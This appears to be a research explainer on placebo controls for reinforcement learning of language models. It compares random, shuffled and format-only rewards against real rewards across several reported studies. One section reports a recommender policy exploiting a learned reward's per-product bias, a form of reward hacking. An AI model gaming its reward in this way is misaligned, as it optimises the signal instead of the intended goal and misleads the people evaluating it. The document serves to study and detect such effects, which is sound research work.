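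To measure this effect, researchers can repeat the policy training with an uninformative reward while keeping the prompts, number of steps and KL penalty the same. A constant reward is the weakest control, because under GRPO every advantage is zero and the policy barely changes. Random rewards produce updates of ordinary size. Shuffling a reward model's scores among the responses to each prompt matches the model most closely, because it preserves the spread of scores within each prompt.

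### Coin tosses as rewards for mathematics

The best-known use of this control comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program gives a reward of 1 if the policy's final answer matches a known one and 0 if it doesn't. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train the math model Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several substitutes for the correct answer. Before training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems.

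| Reward | Condition for a reward of 1 | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Response matches the known answer | 29.1 points |
| Majority vote | Response matches the starting model's most common answer | 27.1 points |
| Incorrect answer | Response matches a common wrong answer | 24.1 points |
| Random | Coin toss | 21.4 points |
| Format | Response puts an answer in a box | 13.8 points |

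With the random arm as the placebo, the placebo gain is 21.4 points and the signal gain is only 7.7. But on AIME 2025, a competition whose questions postdate the model's training data, rewarding correct answers had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed accuracy by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. Llama and OLMo models gained little from random rewards or got worse.

Part of the gain came from Qwen2.5-Math-7B writing Python code more often. Before training, it wrote code in 65% of its responses, although it had no way to run it. Those responses were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. Training with random rewards raised the share with code to as much as 95.6%. If the accuracy of each kind of response had stayed the same, this shift alone would have added about 10 points. Making the untrained model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by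 15.0 points, but the same opening lowered Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's score by 21.6 points.

Such a large gain from a prompt suggests that the starting score was too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that reinforcement learning should at least beat standard prompting with worked examples, which requires no training. Shao and colleagues themselves found that even irrelevant placeholder text in the prompt could raise the model's initial accuracy considerably.

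### Clipping

GRPO often takes several gradient steps on the same batch of responses. To prevent large jumps, it uses clipping, which stops pushing the probability of a token (a word or part of a word) further once it has changed by more than a set proportion, such as 20%. With that limit, a token with a probability of 0.6 can gain 0.12, but a token with a probability of 0.01 can gain only 0.002. Shao and colleagues derived that clipping gives random rewards an average effect, which they would not otherwise have, and argue that this effect strengthens whatever the model already tends to do.

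Shao and colleagues tested whether clipping explains the gain from random rewards by turning it off in the code and, separately, by taking only one step per batch so that no token could reach the clipping limit. Random rewards raised accuracy by about 21 points with clipping and gave no robust gain without it. However, the runs without clipping were very unstable, and some seeds reached high accuracy by chance. Clipping may therefore make the gain more reliable without being necessary for it. Shao and colleagues left the exact mechanism to future work in the paper's first version, but in the February 2026 revision they present clipping as the explanation and warn that such gains need not reflect "genuine capability improvements".

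Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute the role of clipping. They derive an upper bound on its contribution and conclude that the contribution is too small to teach the policy anything. In their analysis, clipping makes the policy's outputs more predictable, which doesn't by itself make them more accurate.

### Contaminated benchmarks

If MATH-500 problems were in Qwen's pretraining data, training on random rewards may only have made the model better at recalling answers. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites a test in which a Qwen2.5 model reconstructed 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from their opening words, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that uninformative rewards switch the model from general reasoning to retrieving stored answers.

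*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) tested the memorization explanation with a generator of new arithmetic problems, which no model could have memorized. On these problems, correct rewards produced steady improvement, but random rewards did not. The small gains on AIME 2025 also fit the memorization explanation.

But contamination can't account for every case. Chen and colleagues found gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models as well as Qwen-Math. They also cite work by Oertell and colleagues in which random rewards gave no consistent improvement and sometimes made performance worse, so even the basic finding varies between laboratories.

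### The strength of the starting model

Chen and colleagues propose instead that random rewards do less damage to a stronger model. Suppose a policy writes eight responses and four receive a reward at random. If two of the eight are wrong, training reinforces one wrong response on average, and if six are wrong, it reinforces three. This helps explain why random rewards don't badly damage strong models, but not why they improve them, because the four penalized responses are on average as accurate as the four rewarded ones.

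In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of the model being trained from that of the model writing the responses. They took two checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B, one from the end of pretraining and one from early in mid-training, a later stage with more task-focused data. Each checkpoint wrote responses to newly generated arithmetic problems. They then trained both checkpoints on each set of responses with identical random rewards. The table summarizes 16 runs per row.

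| Source of responses | Model that learned | Starting accuracy | Best final accuracy | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Pretraining | 2.5% | 9.5% | 0.6 points |
| Pretraining | Mid-training | 13.5% | 80.0% | 4.5 points |
| Mid-training | Pretraining | 2.5% | 14.0% | 2.9 points |
| Mid-training | Mid-training | 13.5% | 57.0% | 13.7 points |

The mid-training checkpoint gained more from the same responses and rewards, so the number of wrong responses that happened to earn a reward can't explain the difference. Large gains were rare, though, which the averages don't show. In the second row, the best run gained 66.5 points, and the other 15 gained about 0.4 points on average.

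Another experiment replaced the question with random tokens. A mid-training checkpoint that started at 20.5% reached up to 68.5% when the prompt still contained the instruction to solve a math problem, but never exceeded 23% when the whole prompt was random. The policy had no problems to solve in either case. Training with the instruction presumably made it more likely to respond in a form it already associated with mathematics.

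Mao and colleagues also proved that independent random rewards carry no information about which answers are correct. This holds for a whole experiment only if nobody uses the correct answers to choose a seed or a stopping point, so average gains are safer evidence than gains from the best runs. Across twelve mid-training checkpoints, the average gain ranged from −11.8 to 26.8 points and exceeded 10 points at only three. The largest average gain came from four of the eight seeds, which ended between 59.0% and 77.5%.

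As of October 2026, Gupta and Joshi treat the dispute as unresolved. The explanations are compatible, since clipping could strengthen a habit, contamination could make that habit raise scores on MATH-500, and the starting model determines which habits are available. The arithmetic results show that a random reward can produce large gains without memorized answers, but they don't show how much memorization contributed to Qwen's 21.4-point gain.

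### Random words as training targets

Placebos have also matched real signals in a loss that trains a policy to predict text. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* trained Qwen3-4B agents on household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based environment, and added a loss for predicting the next observation correctly. The placebos replaced the correct prediction with a prediction from another context, random vocabulary in the same format, or bare random words. The table gives the average success rate over the last six validation checks.

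| Training arm | Seed 0 | Seed 42 | Seed 96 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added loss | 49.5% | | |
| Extra training without a target | 48.9% | | |
| Correct predictions | 69.3% | 63.5% | 50.0% |
| Shuffled predictions | 76.0% | 60.4% | 48.9% |
| Random vocabulary, same format | 73.4% | 77.6% | 60.9% |
| Bare random words | 61.5% | | |

Extra training alone didn't help, so some effect of learning to write new text probably produced the gain. Correct predictions had no visible advantage, averaging 60.9%, compared with 61.8% for shuffled predictions and 70.6% for random vocabulary. With only three seeds per arm, however, the experiment could easily miss a ten-point difference between correct and shuffled predictions.

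The content of the predictions did matter with an 8B model. Two of three runs with correct predictions collapsed to zero success, while the third reached 85.0% in the final evaluation, compared with 45.0% for the baseline. The single run with shuffled predictions did not collapse and scored 79.3%, so a placebo can produce similar gains to a real signal without the same risk.

This loss acts on the policy directly, without preferences or a reward model. Its closest counterpart in reward modeling is GRM's text-generation loss, which also has not been tested with arbitrary text.

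In the same study, adding prediction accuracy as a reward lowered success to 1.0%. Random rewards with the same variance lowered it to 23.4%, so noise accounts for some of the harm but not all of it. These rewards were small compared with the reward for success, but when every attempt in a group fails, they are the main difference in reward between attempts. GRPO's normalization then scales these small differences up to full-sized advantages.

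### Random scores added to a majority vote

The same amplification affects the random control in *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards*. The main reward is 1 for agreeing with the majority answer and −1 otherwise, and the extra score changes it by at most 0.05. If all eight responses agree, the majority reward provides no training signal. Any extra score, even a random one, then produces advantages as large as those from a real disagreement.

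Qwen3-1.7B was trained on 30 competition problems with three kinds of extra reward. One was random, one measured the model's confidence, and one favored responses whose uncertainty varied widely overall but changed smoothly from step to step.

| Reward | Average on four math and science tests | Accuracy at judging solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 25.9% | 67.8% |
| Majority only | 25.5% | 66.8% |
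| Majority plus random score | 26.0% | 68.0% |
| Majority plus confidence | 27.5% | 67.3% |
| Majority plus uncertainty pattern | 27.6% | 68.0% |

On the task of judging whether a solution is correct, the uncertainty score beat the majority-only reward by 1.24 points, with a 95% interval from 0.20 to 2.32. The random score did exactly as well, so the whole improvement was placebo gain. Without the random arm, it would have looked like a real but modest signal. On the math and science tests, the uncertainty score's advantage over random scores was 1.23 points in the paper's uncertainty analysis, with an interval from −0.06 to 2.54, which is suggestive but inconclusive.

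The clearest result came from ordinary fine-tuning on correct responses, where weighting them by the uncertainty score beat equal weights by 1.93 points (0.44 to 3.44). Equal weights do not vary, so variation in the weights could itself have contributed to this gain.

The paper's main comparisons don't include the better-matched control it proposes, which shuffles the real extra scores among the responses that agree with the majority. Part of the real scores' advantage over random scores could therefore still come from a difference in their spread.

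### A learned reward that random rewards did not match

In an experiment on product recommendations, random rewards barely changed the policy, while a learned reward changed it substantially. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Gets Hacked in a Collaborative Reward for LLM Recommenders*, trained a small language model to suggest a customer's next purchase. The learned reward came from a separate model trained on many customers' purchase histories. They counted how many different products the policy ranked first across all test customers, using two ways of encoding products as tokens.

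| Products and encoding | Before training | Random reward | Learned reward | Learned reward minus product average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty, several tokens | 1,317 | 1,313 | 837 | 1,830 |
| Sports, several tokens | 840 | 840 | 169 | 699 |
| Beauty, one token | 857 | 878 | 544 | 829 |
| Sports, one token | 463 | 459 | 168 | 266 |

The learned reward sharply narrowed the recommendations, often with little change in accuracy. Random rewards with otherwise identical settings didn't, so the narrowing must come from something in the learned scores. Li and colleagues traced much of it to each product's average score across customers. Training on that average alone left only 32 different top products in the first setting, and subtracting it from the reward broadened the recommendations in all four settings.

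The control worked only because the random-reward and learned-reward runs used the same hyperparameters. At a learning rate about three times higher, random rewards reduced the count in the last setting from 463 to 356. Comparing that run with a learned-reward run at the original rate would have overstated the effect of ordinary training.

### Shuffled scores for preference reward models

None of these experiments trained a policy with a reward model fitted to pairwise preferences, but they do show that an improvement over the starting policy doesn't prove that such a reward model was informative. They don't establish how large the placebo gain would be in a new setting, because it varied widely even between checkpoints of one model.

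The random-reward results also don't show that preference reward models work mainly as placebos. Closer evidence comes from Malik and colleagues, who tested deliberately poor reward models. These produced worse policies than better reward models from the same lineage, so most of the improvement depended on the scores. However, the worst of them was far below the guessing rate, which made it misleading rather than uninformative.

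A random control cannot rule out gains that come from rewarding surface features such as format and length. Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, rewarded Qwen2.5-Math-7B only for mathematical formatting and a moderate length. Its average on three benchmarks rose from 36.6% to 56.8%, compared with 53.0% for training on correct answers. With clipping disabled, the average still reached 55.0%. A reward model that had learned only these features would easily beat shuffled scores, so a policy experiment also needs an arm that rewards format and length alone.

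Best-of-n avoids the placebo problem. If the scores are random, the selected response is on average no better than the policy's ordinary output, so any reliable gain in quality must come from information in the scores.

For reinforcement learning, the team with the confidence ratings needs two shuffled controls. To test what the ratings add, it should shuffle them before fitting the reward model. To test what the reward model contributes as a whole, it should shuffle the finished model's scores among the responses to each prompt, reshuffling at every step. The team should run several seeds, choose the final checkpoint in advance, and repeat the comparison with a second model family.

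Suppose the policies beat the starting policy 54% of the time with shuffled scores, 61% with a reward model trained on shuffled ratings, and 62% with one trained on real ratings. Of the 12 points above an even split, 4 would come from training on any scores with that distribution, 7 from the annotators' choices and any regularization by the shuffled ratings, and only 1 from the information in the real ratings.
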